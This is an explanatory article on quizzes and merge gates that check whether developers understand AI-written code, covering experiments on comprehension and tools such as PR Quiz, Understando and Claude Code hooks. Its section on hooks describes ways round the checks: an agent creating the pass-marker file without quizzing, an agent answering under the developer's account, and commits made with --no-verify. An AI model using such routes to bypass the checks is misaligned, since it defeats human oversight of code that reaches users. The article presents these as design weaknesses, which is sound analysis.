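# Quizzes and comprehension checks for AI-generated code

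## What is a comprehension check on AI-written code, and what is it meant to prevent?

A comprehension check is a quiz or a request for an explanation that tests whether a person understands a change to a program's code. Some software developers now use these checks for AI-written code because AI systems produce changes faster than people can read them.

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the checkout to retry failed card payments. She describes the feature in two sentences to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs code on a person's instructions. Ten minutes later, the agent has edited four files and run the project's automated tests, which all pass. Before she can add the change to the shop's code, three questions appear on her screen. What happens, step by step, when a payment fails once and then goes through? What happens if the bank takes the money but its reply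 never arrives? Why does the new code retry from a background queue instead of retrying at once while the customer waits? If she cannot answer the second question, she does not know whether the shop will charge some customers twice.

### From prompt to merge

The developer's instruction to the agent is called a prompt. The agent's edits make up a diff, a list of the lines added to and removed from the code. A commit records the diff in the project's history, usually on a branch, which is a working copy that nobody else depends on yet. A pull request then offers the change to the rest of the team for review, and a merge brings it into the shared code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agents can also create branches and open pull requests, with varying amounts of human direction.

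A check can happen at several points on this path. A hook, which is a command or prompt that a tool runs automatically at a set event, can start the check just before the commit. A reviewer can ask the questions on the pull request, or a program can post them there. After the merge, a team can also ask once a quarter whether anyone can still explain a given file. A check that blocks the change until the person passes is called a gate. If the check doesn't block the change, a developer in a hurry can skip it.

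Timing also affects what the questions can cover. While the agent's session is still open, its context window (the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once) may hold the prompt, the files the agent read and the approaches it tried and dropped. The agent can draw its questions from all of these. A check run a month later can use only the code and any notes somebody kept.

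### What tests and code review already cover

An automated test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Tests are good at catching regressions, behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. But nobody can write a test for behaviour that nobody thought of, as the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt*. His example is an item that turns completely transparent while a user drags it across the screen. Agents often write the tests as well as the code, and *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share mistaken assumptions. If the agent in the shop never considered a lost reply from the bank, it probably wrote no test for one, so the passing tests don't rule out the double charge.

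Code review has a broader purpose than a comprehension check. Rahman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, credit it with finding defects and spreading knowledge of the code through a team. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, thinks that within teams the human side should now come first. When a colleague submits AI-written code full of needless error handling, he could paste his complaint into the model and have it fix the code. He raises it with the colleague instead, because they disagree about what the system already guarantees and he wants them to agree.

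Reviewers usually assume that whoever submits code understands it, but they are less sure when an AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when an AI had written the code, and for 14.6% when a person had. For an AI-written change, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve it, against 28.5% for a human-written one, and fewer were satisfied with test coverage. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may be less careful when they are busy. Osmani writes that a junior engineer can now generate code faster than a senior one can audit it, so tidy-looking changes get approved by people who have not understood them. A reviewer can add a comprehension check by asking the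 author to explain the change, but ordinary review does not require this.

### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Developers have two names for this loss of understanding, both based on technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the later work created by shipping immature code early. Osmani defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human genuinely understands. His March 2026 essay helped spread the term, but Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits Jason Gorman with introducing it. Ahmad also explains that comprehension debt is hard to see because it consists of what developers do not know about the code, which no test or code scanner examines. Tools can look for technical debt because it is in the code itself.

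The term "cognitive debt" has changed meaning. Kosmyna and colleagues used it in 2025 for an effect on individuals, in a study of 54 people who wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a *Comment on* that study, argue for a more conservative reading of its results. By October 2025 Simon Højberg was applying the term to coding with language models, in a passage that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt*, then gave it the meaning most developers now know. Within a week, Willison (2026) called her post the best explanation of the term he had seen.

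Storey starts from Peter Naur's old argument that a program is not only its source code but also a theory in the developers' minds of what the code does, how it carries out their intentions and how they could change it. She describes a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when she investigated further, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey mentions no AI tools in that course, so the episode is evidence that a hurried team can stop understanding its own program. She further claims that agents make this more likely.

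Many writers use "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for teams, though usage is loose. Definitions differ more consequentially on which gaps in understanding count as debt. Osmani counts every line that no human understands. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) compares the understanding people have with the understanding their present or future work requires. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), which reports an experiment on how well people understand code they produced with a model, likewise defines an individual's debt relative to a specific task. Under these narrower definitions, code that nobody will need to work on adds no debt, so a comprehension check on it would prevent nothing.

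### Three purposes of a check

People who propose comprehension checks want different things from them, and they do not always say which.

Some checks are meant to measure understanding. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that a programmer working by hand on unfamiliar code gets nowhere without understanding it, so the work itself tests her understanding. When an agent's change has already passed its tests, that obstacle is gone and she has to judge her own understanding, which people do poorly. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, the finding that people think they understand devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they do. He infers, plausibly, that the illusion extends to code. A check that measures understanding replaces the developer's impression of herself with evidence. The most useful evidence is of operational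 understanding, the ability to predict what the code does, change it, find faults in it and test it without the agent's help. Recall of names, facts or explanations is easier to test, but a developer may have it without any of those abilities.

Other checks are meant to make the person think, and the score hardly matters. Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students on a Swedish software project course. One student described rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it. Ahmad calls this a comprehension gate, although nobody asked the student any questions. Some coding tools have learning modes with a similar aim, which leave small pieces of the program for the developer to write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, nobody has yet evaluated whether these modes close the gap.

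The third aim is to establish who is responsible for the change. Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes Willison's rule for production-quality work: he won't commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a formal version for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people who directed it to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, development of that work would stop until they had fixed the problem. Each key aspect would need a responsible human who understood it, though no single person would have to understand everything. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, and they cite a 1996 experiment in which people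 who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more.

A design that serves one of these aims can undermine another. Showing the right answer after a wrong attempt helps a person learn, but makes their next attempt an unreliable measure of what they understand. A signed statement that "I have read and understood this change" establishes who is responsible, but is almost no evidence that the person understood it.

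### What practitioners propose

The review by Tavantzis and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, is the fullest record of what developers recommend. They searched the grey literature, which is material outside peer-reviewed journals, such as blog posts and company engineering articles. They scored 135 candidate sources on criteria such as the author's expertise and the evidence behind the claims, and kept 76, of which 58 were articles by practitioners.

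They use "comprehension gate" for any practice that requires developers to show they understand AI-generated code before they accept or merge it. The term covers more than quizzes, ranging from a personal rule never to ship code one cannot explain to an agent configuration that quizzes the developer and blocks the commit until she can explain the code. One source lists what the author of a change should be able to explain: the happy path (what happens when nothing goes wrong), the failure modes, and the reason for choosing this approach. The three questions in the payment example follow that list. Another source recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it reaches production, as Storey also suggested in her February post.

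Tavantzis and colleagues advise reviewers who get no good explanation to treat this as a gap to close before merging, not as grounds for rejecting the pull request. They also advise teams that collect comprehension scores to keep them at team level, because developers whose employer judges them by their scores have a reason to hide what they don't know.

None of this is evidence that gates work. The review records proposals but leaves testing them to future research. It also doesn't count how often each proposal occurs, because people who blog about AI are not a representative sample of developers. The 76 sources are not independent of one another either. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, and many of the accounts respond to it. Storey is also one of the review's nine authors. The team excluded posts that merely restated her position, but agreement among the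 76 sources is still weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones would be.

### How much understanding does a change need?

Developers have always relied on code they did not fully understand, such as libraries (ready-made code that other people maintain) and fragments copied from the web. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that gaps in one person's knowledge do no harm as long as someone else on the team can fill them. In their view, AI changes the scale and speed of this reliance. Unlike a popular library, payment code that an agent wrote this morning also has no maintainers who know it and no large group of users to run into its faults early.

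Short-lived code is a stronger exception. In "vibe coding", a person lets the model write code and gives it little attention. Steve Krouse, quoted in Willison (2025), thinks this is perfect for prototypes and throwaway projects, because code only becomes a burden if someone has to maintain it. A source in the grey-literature review makes the same exception.

Other critics doubt that the problem needs a new remedy. Michael Würsch and others told Storey that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and extensive testing should already prevent the loss of knowledge. In *cognitive debt revisited*, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but points to incentives. AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back for their understanding to keep up.

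The most radical objection comes from Understanding Data's *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026), a reply to Osmani which argues that "Debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt." If a model can explain any file with little effort when someone needs it, then learning the file in advance is wasted effort. Some teams already work roughly this way. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who hand bugs in code they cannot understand back to the agent and rely on regression tests to check the repair. Krouse compares the habit to paying off one credit card with another. Who is right depends partly on how well agents repair code, which is improving, and partly on whether anyone would notice a bad repair that passes the tests, which still requires somebody to know what the code is supposed to do.

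So a check is most justified when a wrong change would do a lot of harm and the code will last. One source in the review names authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations as areas that need particularly strong human ownership. The shop's retry feature falls into one of these areas, unlike a script that someone runs once and deletes.

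## How much do developers understand of code that AI wrote for them?

Comprehension checks are worth having only if developers would otherwise understand too little of the code they ship. Five small, recent experiments have measured how much people understand after working with an AI model. In the two largest, people who had AI help did worse on tests of understanding than people who worked by hand. The other three found no reliable difference, even where AI made the work much faster. Most participants across the five used a chat assistant, which leaves more of the work to the person than a coding agent does.

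### Knowledge of the tools the code depends on

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to complete two short Python tasks with Trio, a library they said they had never used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program can work on one job while another waits, for instance for a reply from a server. All participants had written instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI.

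The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails with an unhandled error. Others were about what a given piece of code did or what was wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that syntax mistakes wouldn't lower the scores.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, summarizes the study's average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

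The gap between the AI and non-AI groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but their screen recordings offer a plausible explanation. The median participant ran into three errors in the non-AI group and one in the AI group. Fixing some of those errors taught participants concepts that were on the quiz. Someone who forgets the keyword "await", for example, gets a warning that a function never ran and has to work out why. Most people in the AI group had code that worked the first time, so they didn't learn the concepts this way.

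The quiz tested knowledge of Trio, though, not of the code each person had just submitted. A participant might know exactly what her two functions do but not how Trio passes errors from one task to another. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether an agent handled errors properly when she reviews its work.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch screen recordings to confirm that people had followed the rules. A team that lets its developers take a quiz unsupervised can't confirm that they answered without AI.

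### Finding faults in the code itself

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understood their own programs. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, and each received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each person solved one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers accepted only solutions that passed their tests. They did not mention that a comprehension test would follow, because people who expected one might have studied the code more than they normally would.

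The experimenter then put small deliberate faults (mutations) into the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a limit that is off by one. Participants searched for them without running the code or using any other tool. There were four faults in each program they had produced and five in the one they had never seen.

| | Wrote it by hand | Produced it with a model | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
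| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked faults that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues tested only the time per fault for statistical significance, using a model that adjusts for the task and the participant's skills. All three differences were significant, but the one between handwritten and generated code only just was (p = 0.043). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 38% less time per fault for handwritten code. The researchers did not test speed and thoroughness separately, so either difference alone might be due to chance. The evidence for an advantage of generated code over unseen code is much stronger (p < 0.001). People who write prompts, judge the output and fit it into a program evidently learn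 something about the code.

The time saved may not make up for this loss. Participants took 14 and a half minutes on average to program with the model and almost 25 minutes without it. They spent only half a minute longer searching the generated code for faults, but they also missed more of them. In an online shop's payment code, a missed fault can do harm that far outweighs the ten minutes saved. The programs were also tiny, and three participants who noticed little or no difference at this size expected one in larger programs.

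Part of the advantage of handwritten code may be memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the faults in handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have partly measured recall, but argue that memory and comprehension both help a developer who has to repair the code later.

### Working code without better understanding

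Before AI assistants, developers who added a working feature to an unfamiliar program usually learned something about the program in the process. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) examined whether this still holds when GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor, writes much of the code. Fifteen graduate students had 30 minutes to add a feature to a 3,818-line sports web application without Copilot, then 30 minutes to add a comparable feature with it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the application, such as which function to inspect for a given bug and what would change if someone removed a certain block of code.

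With Copilot, the students completed the first part of the feature in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their average comprehension score was 48% with Copilot and 52% without. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), and eight students scored lower with Copilot while seven scored higher. One student pasted in Copilot's first solution and passed all 13 tests, but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got no points on the questions about removing code. Students who passed more tests with Copilot did not score reliably higher or lower on comprehension.

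This result doesn't show that Copilot left understanding unharmed. A test with 15 people can easily miss a moderate loss. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they were allowed to use Copilot. Qiao and colleagues point out that this familiarity should have raised the second score. It may have hidden a loss that Copilot caused.

Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) had a similar result with 21 developers who modified an unfamiliar web application. Qiao and colleagues report that comprehension was comparable with and without AI, although the task outcomes differed. However, according to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh's team identified a type of "AI-steered" developer who did well only with AI assistance and struggled with questions about the code and with new tasks that required the same knowledge. A team may therefore include people who can't maintain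 the code they submitted, even if its average understanding hasn't fallen.

### Do developers notice what they don't understand?

Developers would need comprehension checks less if they could tell when they hadn't understood code well enough and needed to read more. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) found in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* that people can misjudge at least how much effort it takes them to understand code. In their study, 20 students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the students could ask Google's chatbot Gemini questions, but they couldn't use it during the four-question quiz that followed. The researchers wrote the code themselves for the study, so the experiment is about AI explanations of code, not AI-written code.

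While the students worked, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their attention is occupied, so the delay measures mental workload. Reaction times were 11.2% longer when the students had AI. Their answers to two standard questionnaires about effort and difficulty showed no significant difference. White and colleagues attribute the extra load to the added work of writing prompts and comparing the chatbot's answers with the code.

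Reaction times were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when students could no longer use the chatbot. White and colleagues suspect that students who had relied on it understood the code less well and found the questions harder. They acknowledge that a higher workload can also be a sign of deeper engagement, which helps people remember. The quiz scores don't show which explanation is right, because they averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on half of the quizzes with AI and on 58.3% of those without it. With scores this close to the maximum, the quiz couldn't show much benefit from AI, and its questions may have been too easy to expose a shallow understanding.

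People seem to be better at judging their own understanding. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 12 said they understood their handwritten code better than their generated code, 18 rated the two the same, and three rated the generated code higher. The ratings had some predictive value, since each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per fault. In the Trio experiment, too, participants who had worked without AI correctly believed they had learned more. These results only partly support Spinellis's expectation that the illusion of explanatory depth will mislead programmers about AI-written code.

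Developers who know they understand code poorly do not always read it more carefully. Ten of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. The screen recordings show no obvious extra testing or rereading of generated code, although the model had saved people time they could have used for it. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." A comprehension check could help him even if he learned nothing new about his understanding, because he would have to deal with the problem before committing the code.

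### Habits that go with better understanding

People who used AI often differed more from each other than they did, on average, from people who worked without it. Shen and Tamkin used the screen recordings to sort the participants in the AI group into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
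| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The highest-scoring pattern is also the most like a comprehension check, because it includes a round of questions after the code. But only two people used it, and they asked the questions rather than answering them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own way of working, so the pattern may reflect the person as much as the method. Someone curious about Trio will ask more about it and probably remember more, while someone who is lost will keep asking the assistant for repairs and would perhaps have scored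 badly without it too. Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so spending extra time on the code doesn't seem to be enough.

Oertel and colleagues looked for something similar by measuring how much of each final program came from the model and how much of their prompts people had copied from the task description. Time per fault rose with each measure, most steeply when both were high. The researchers had not planned this analysis either, and it rests on one small program per person.

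Qiao and colleagues split their 15 students at the median comprehension score and compared how the higher group of eight and the lower group of seven had spent the Copilot session. Students in the higher group went back to look at the code after writing or inserting some of it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times in the lower group (p = 0.001). They also spent about twice as large a share of the session writing code. They spent 8.2% of the session reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the lower group.

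This result can't establish that inspecting generated code more often helps developers understand it, though the advice to do so may well be sound. In groups of seven and eight, one or two unusually active students can shift the average a good deal. The researchers also compared many behaviours, and the largest of many differences in a small sample tends to exaggerate the true one. The higher group switched between activities of every kind more often (119 times against 71), so frequent inspection may be just one sign of a busier way of working.

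Inspecting code may improve understanding. But a student who already understands the application knows where to look and what to look for, so understanding may also lead to inspection. Or stronger programmers may do more of both. The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish between these three explanations. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but couldn't distinguish between them either. Researchers would need to randomly assign who inspects or explains the code, as they can in an experiment with an explanation gate.

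*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials on other kinds of work, with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI access can also increase learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a non-programming experiment with students, one session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Those students were trying to learn, whereas participants in the programming experiments were mostly trying to finish a task.

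### From short experiments to professional work with agents

Differences in what the experiments tested may partly explain their conflicting averages. The clearest losses appeared when people had to know a new library or find faults in code they had just produced. In the experiments without a reliable difference, which were also the smallest, participants answered questions about an existing application or a short piece of someone else's code, which they had to read whether or not they had AI. None of the five experiments showed that using AI improved people's understanding of code, and finished, working code was not a dependable sign in any of them that its author understood it.

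Two of the five experiments tested only students, and Oertel's included some, but inexperience can't fully explain the losses. Anthropic calls the programmers in the Trio study mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and participants without AI scored higher than those with it at every level of experience. They all lacked experience with Trio. A professional who has maintained the same system for years starts with knowledge that none of the participants had, and may understand a small change to it at a glance. But she is also responsible for far more code than one Java method, and the agent's changes to it accumulate. The experiments lasted roughly one to two hours, too short to show whether small gaps in understanding add up over months of such changes.

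The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o in a chat window. Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model locally with reasoning turned off, and it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the task description alone. Their participants had to notice the errors, ask again and fit the answer into the program. A current agent does most of this itself. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect agents to reduce learning further and regard their own result as a lower bound. The four people in their study who worked most like an agent's user, having the AI write all the code, averaged 39% on the quiz. An experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) is consistent with their prediction, since students who built a website with a coding agent scored lower on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

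Better models could also make the code easier to understand. Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's output may be closer to what developers expect, and several of their participants blamed their difficulties on generated code that used unfamiliar functions or was needlessly complex. Readable code would help with each change, but it would not give developers more time to read, and an agent that edits four files in ten minutes leaves them much more code to read than participants had in these experiments.

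## How do the existing quizzes and gates work?

Several developers have published tools that block, or at least slow, an agent's change until a person answers questions about it. In nearly all of them, a language model reads the diff and writes the questions. The tools differ mostly in who must answer and how easily that person can proceed after a wrong answer.

### Gates on the pull request

Suppose the developer at the online shop opens a pull request with the new payment retry, and a colleague reads it and clicks "Approve". If the team has installed dkamm's *PR Quiz*, that click starts a quiz for the colleague. PR Quiz is a GitHub Action, a program that the code-hosting site GitHub runs when a chosen event happens in a project. It uses an OpenAI model to write multiple-choice questions about the change and shows them on a temporary web page. By default, the reviewer has three attempts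 and ten minutes. The time limit is only meant to keep the program from running indefinitely.

The developer, dkamm, designed the quiz for people who review an agent's work. When the agent opened the pull request, the reviewer may be the only person who has looked at the code. The quiz runs only after an approval, which saves tokens because reviews that ask for changes don't trigger it. The default settings exclude lock files and other generated files, and skip pull requests that change fewer than 100 lines. But size is a poor guide to risk. If the agent wrote the payment retry in 80 lines, the team could merge it without a quiz, even if it charges some customers twice.

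The model that writes the questions gets only the changed code and the comments on the pull request, according to *Show HN*, dkamm's July 2025 post announcing the tool on the programmers' forum Hacker News. It can write a question about what the retry code does after a failed payment, but probably not about how the retry fits with the shop's existing refund system, because the refund code isn't in the diff. When a commenter wondered how much a quiz could add to code review, dkamm replied that the questions might improve if the model also had the rest of the project, the design documents and earlier discussions.

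Commit Comprehension Gate, which IslandBytes describes in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, quizzes the author of a change instead of the reviewer. When someone opens a pull request, the tool sends the diff to Anthropic's model Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions. The tool posts them as a comment, and the author replies in the same thread. She must answer all three correctly before she can merge, but she can try as often as she likes. The questions stay the same until she pushes new commits, so she could find the right answers by elimination.

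The tool grades her answers by comparing them with an answer key, without calling the model again. IslandBytes didn't want to run a database, so the tool stores the key in the same comment as the questions, in a part that GitHub doesn't display. The key is in base64, which writes data as ordinary characters but doesn't encrypt it, so anyone who gets the comment's source text can decode the answers.

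Only the author's account can pass this gate, which IslandBytes says keeps out helpful teammates and bots. But the tool checks only the account, so an agent logged in as the developer could answer for her. If the agent opened the pull request under its own account, no human would count as the author.

PR Guard (Mohammad, 2025) also asks the pull request's author three questions, but she answers in her own words. An LLM judge (a language model that grades free-text answers) then decides whether she understands the change. If not, according to the tool's page on Product Hunt, a site for new products (*PR Guard*, 2025), she gets an explanation and the pull request stays blocked until she gives better answers. She can't pass by trying every option, but the result depends on a model's judgment instead of a fixed answer key. Mohammad wants contributors to understand what they submit, so that reviewers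 don't have to work it out for them. He isn't trying to detect AI-generated code.

None of these programs can stop a merge alone. Each reports a pass or a failure to GitHub, which refuses the merge only if the team has marked that report as required. The setup instructions for IslandBytes include this step, but the three setup steps for PR Quiz don't mention it, so a team that follows them exactly may end up with a quiz that people can ignore. A commenter on dkamm's post noted that the author could also avoid the quiz by submitting a pull request that removes it. Someone else suggested requiring human review of any change to the project's GitHub Actions before it is merged.

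A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks. sphinx-ci, a similar tool that starts when someone types "/sphinx" on a pull request, is "fail-open", meaning the pull request can go ahead if the tool's server is down or the model takes longer than 30 seconds. This suits a team that has to repair its shop in the middle of the night, but it lets some changes through without any questions.

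### Quizzes inside the agent's session

The developer may be working on something else by the time a pull request is open, so some quizzes run earlier, in the agent's session. The examples below are skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a file of written instructions that the agent reads when a certain task comes up. The agent that wrote the change therefore also writes the questions and grades the answers.

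claytonkim's *Understando* runs when the developer wants to commit. The agent retrieves the staged diff, which contains the changes that will go into the commit, and lets her choose between easy, medium and hard questions. It then asks five questions one at a time, about 60% of them multiple choice and the rest free text. The instructions tell the agent to be lenient and to accept answers that show understanding even if they aren't perfectly worded. She needs 80%, or four out of five. If she scores less, the agent shows her the correct answers with explanations and offers a new set of questions. She can also skip the quiz, in which case the agent displays what claytonkim calls a "shame message" and makes the commit anyway.

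potatoman03's *Code Comprehension Skill* gives the question writer more to work with than the diff. After every edit, the agent is supposed to record the user's request, the decisions it made, the alternatives it rejected and the edge cases it handled. The agent in the shop could use such a record to ask why it chose a background queue. It could hardly get that question from the diff alone, which shows the queue but not the option the agent turned down. The answer key will then be the agent's own account of its reasons, right or wrong.

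By default, the quiz has three questions and a pass mark of 60%, so the developer needs two correct answers. The agent presents all the questions together, which potatoman03 claims makes the quiz about three times faster, though this figure comes from counting one exchange instead of three, not from timing anyone. In "commit mode", the quiz waits until the developer tries to commit. In "strict mode", which potatoman03 recommends for people learning a new technology, the quiz follows each piece of generated code, and the agent is not supposed to do anything else until the developer passes. A developer who fails can try again, ask for an explanation of the code or skip the quiz. If she skips it, the tool logs the skip and resets her streak of passed quizzes to zero.

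Other skills are stricter or more relaxed. ClaudSkills' *Quizzing Before Approving* describes one in which the agent asks reviewers five to seven questions in three rounds, on topics such as alternatives, failure modes and the trickiest lines. After a wrong answer, the agent gives more context but not the solution, and it keeps asking until the reviewer passes. The skill in skills.sh's *Code Comprehension Quiz* starts only when the user asks for it. The drawback, as Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* points out, is that someone has to remember to run such a skill every time.

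### How a hook stops a commit

A written instruction is only text in the agent's context window, and the agent may not follow it. For example, noobygains's *comprehension check* prohibits committing AI-generated code before the developer has read a walkthrough of it, but the instruction alone can't stop the agent from committing. Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge* therefore recommends backing up a skill with a hook when its policy must always hold.

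Claude Code runs a hook automatically, whether or not the model remembers that it exists. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains the process with a hook that prevents the agent from deleting files. A hook for a quiz can work the same way:

1. The agent decides to run the command "git commit". Before carrying it out, Claude Code triggers an event called PreToolUse.
2. Claude Code compares the command with the hook's filters, which might select only commits.
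3. If the command matches, Claude Code starts the hook's script and passes it the full command.
4. The script looks for a sign that the developer has passed the quiz, such as a marker file in the project folder. If it finds none, it returns the decision "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code cancels the command and shows the agent the reason. The agent can then start the quiz and try the commit again afterwards.

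If the script finds the marker file, it ends without returning a decision. Claude Code then applies its normal permission rules and may still prompt the developer to confirm the commit.

A hook enforces only what its script checks. Understando's hook allows the commit if the marker file exists. The agent creates this file after either a pass or a skip, so the hook treats the two alike. The hook would also allow the commit if the agent created the file without giving a quiz.

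Potatoman03's pre-commit hook has a similar weakness. Git runs the hook automatically before each commit, and the hook cancels the commit if a file of pending quizzes lists any changes. But the agent has to add each change to that file, and only a written instruction tells it to do so. If the agent skips this step, the hook finds no pending quizzes and the commit goes through. Both tools thus enforce one step but not the earlier step it depends on. A sturdier hook could compare the staged diff with a record of the diffs that the developer has passed a quiz on, although something other than the agent would have to write that record.

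The developer can get around the hooks too. PreToolUse applies only to the agent's actions, so she can open another window and type the commit command herself. A Git hook would catch that commit, but she can skip the hook with `--no-verify`. The message that potatoman03's hook displays includes this option.

How hard it is to remove a Claude Code hook depends on where it is defined. A developer can delete a hook in her personal settings. A hook in the project's settings file can be shared with the whole team along with the code. Administrators can define managed hooks for an organization, which employees can't disable from their own settings. A hook in a skill file runs only after someone invokes the skill, and only for the rest of that session, so it would have no effect on a developer who never starts the quiz.

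A required check on the pull request is harder to avoid than any hook on the developer's machine, because GitHub applies it to every change no matter how the developer made the commit. A team that wants to ask questions early and also enforce a firm rule could quiz developers during the coding session and require the result before the merge. None of the tools described here connects a quiz in the session to a check on the pull request.

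### Checks that block nothing

Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, uses a quiz with no hook or merge rule to enforce it. He doesn't send code to others until he can pass a quiz on it, and he follows the same rule when he reviews their code (*Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt 2026). He started after he couldn't answer a coworker's basic question about a pull request he thought he had understood. In a recording of the talk, he says the quiz has since caught him a shocking number of times, but he gives no count.

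Litt's quiz comes at the end of an explanation. The prompt, which he published in *Explain Diff*, has the agent explore the code around the change and then write one long page. The page first covers how the existing system works, then the main idea of the change with small made-up examples, and then the new code in an order that makes sense to a reader. Five multiple-choice questions follow, which should be hard enough to require understanding the change but should not be trick questions. When the reader clicks an option, the page immediately shows whether it is correct and why.

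Litt's quiz would make a weak gate, since anyone can click until the right option appears, and a person who has just read the explanation may answer from memory. But he uses it for his own understanding, not to prove anything to an employer. He expects and welcomes agents getting better at checking their own work, but he still wants to understand the code so that he can come up with the next idea for it. He thinks people who don't know how a system works have fewer ideas about where to take it. The quiz is a "speed regulator" that keeps the work from moving faster than he can understand it.

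*I'm the new hire on a codebase I didn't write* (Berdy, 2026) describes a quiz about the whole system rather than one change. A few months after joining Mergify, which makes tools for merging pull requests, Thomas Berdy was adding to its code almost every day, but Claude typed much of it. To learn how the program behaves, he wrote a skill that asks him one multiple-choice question a day. He got three of the first ten right.

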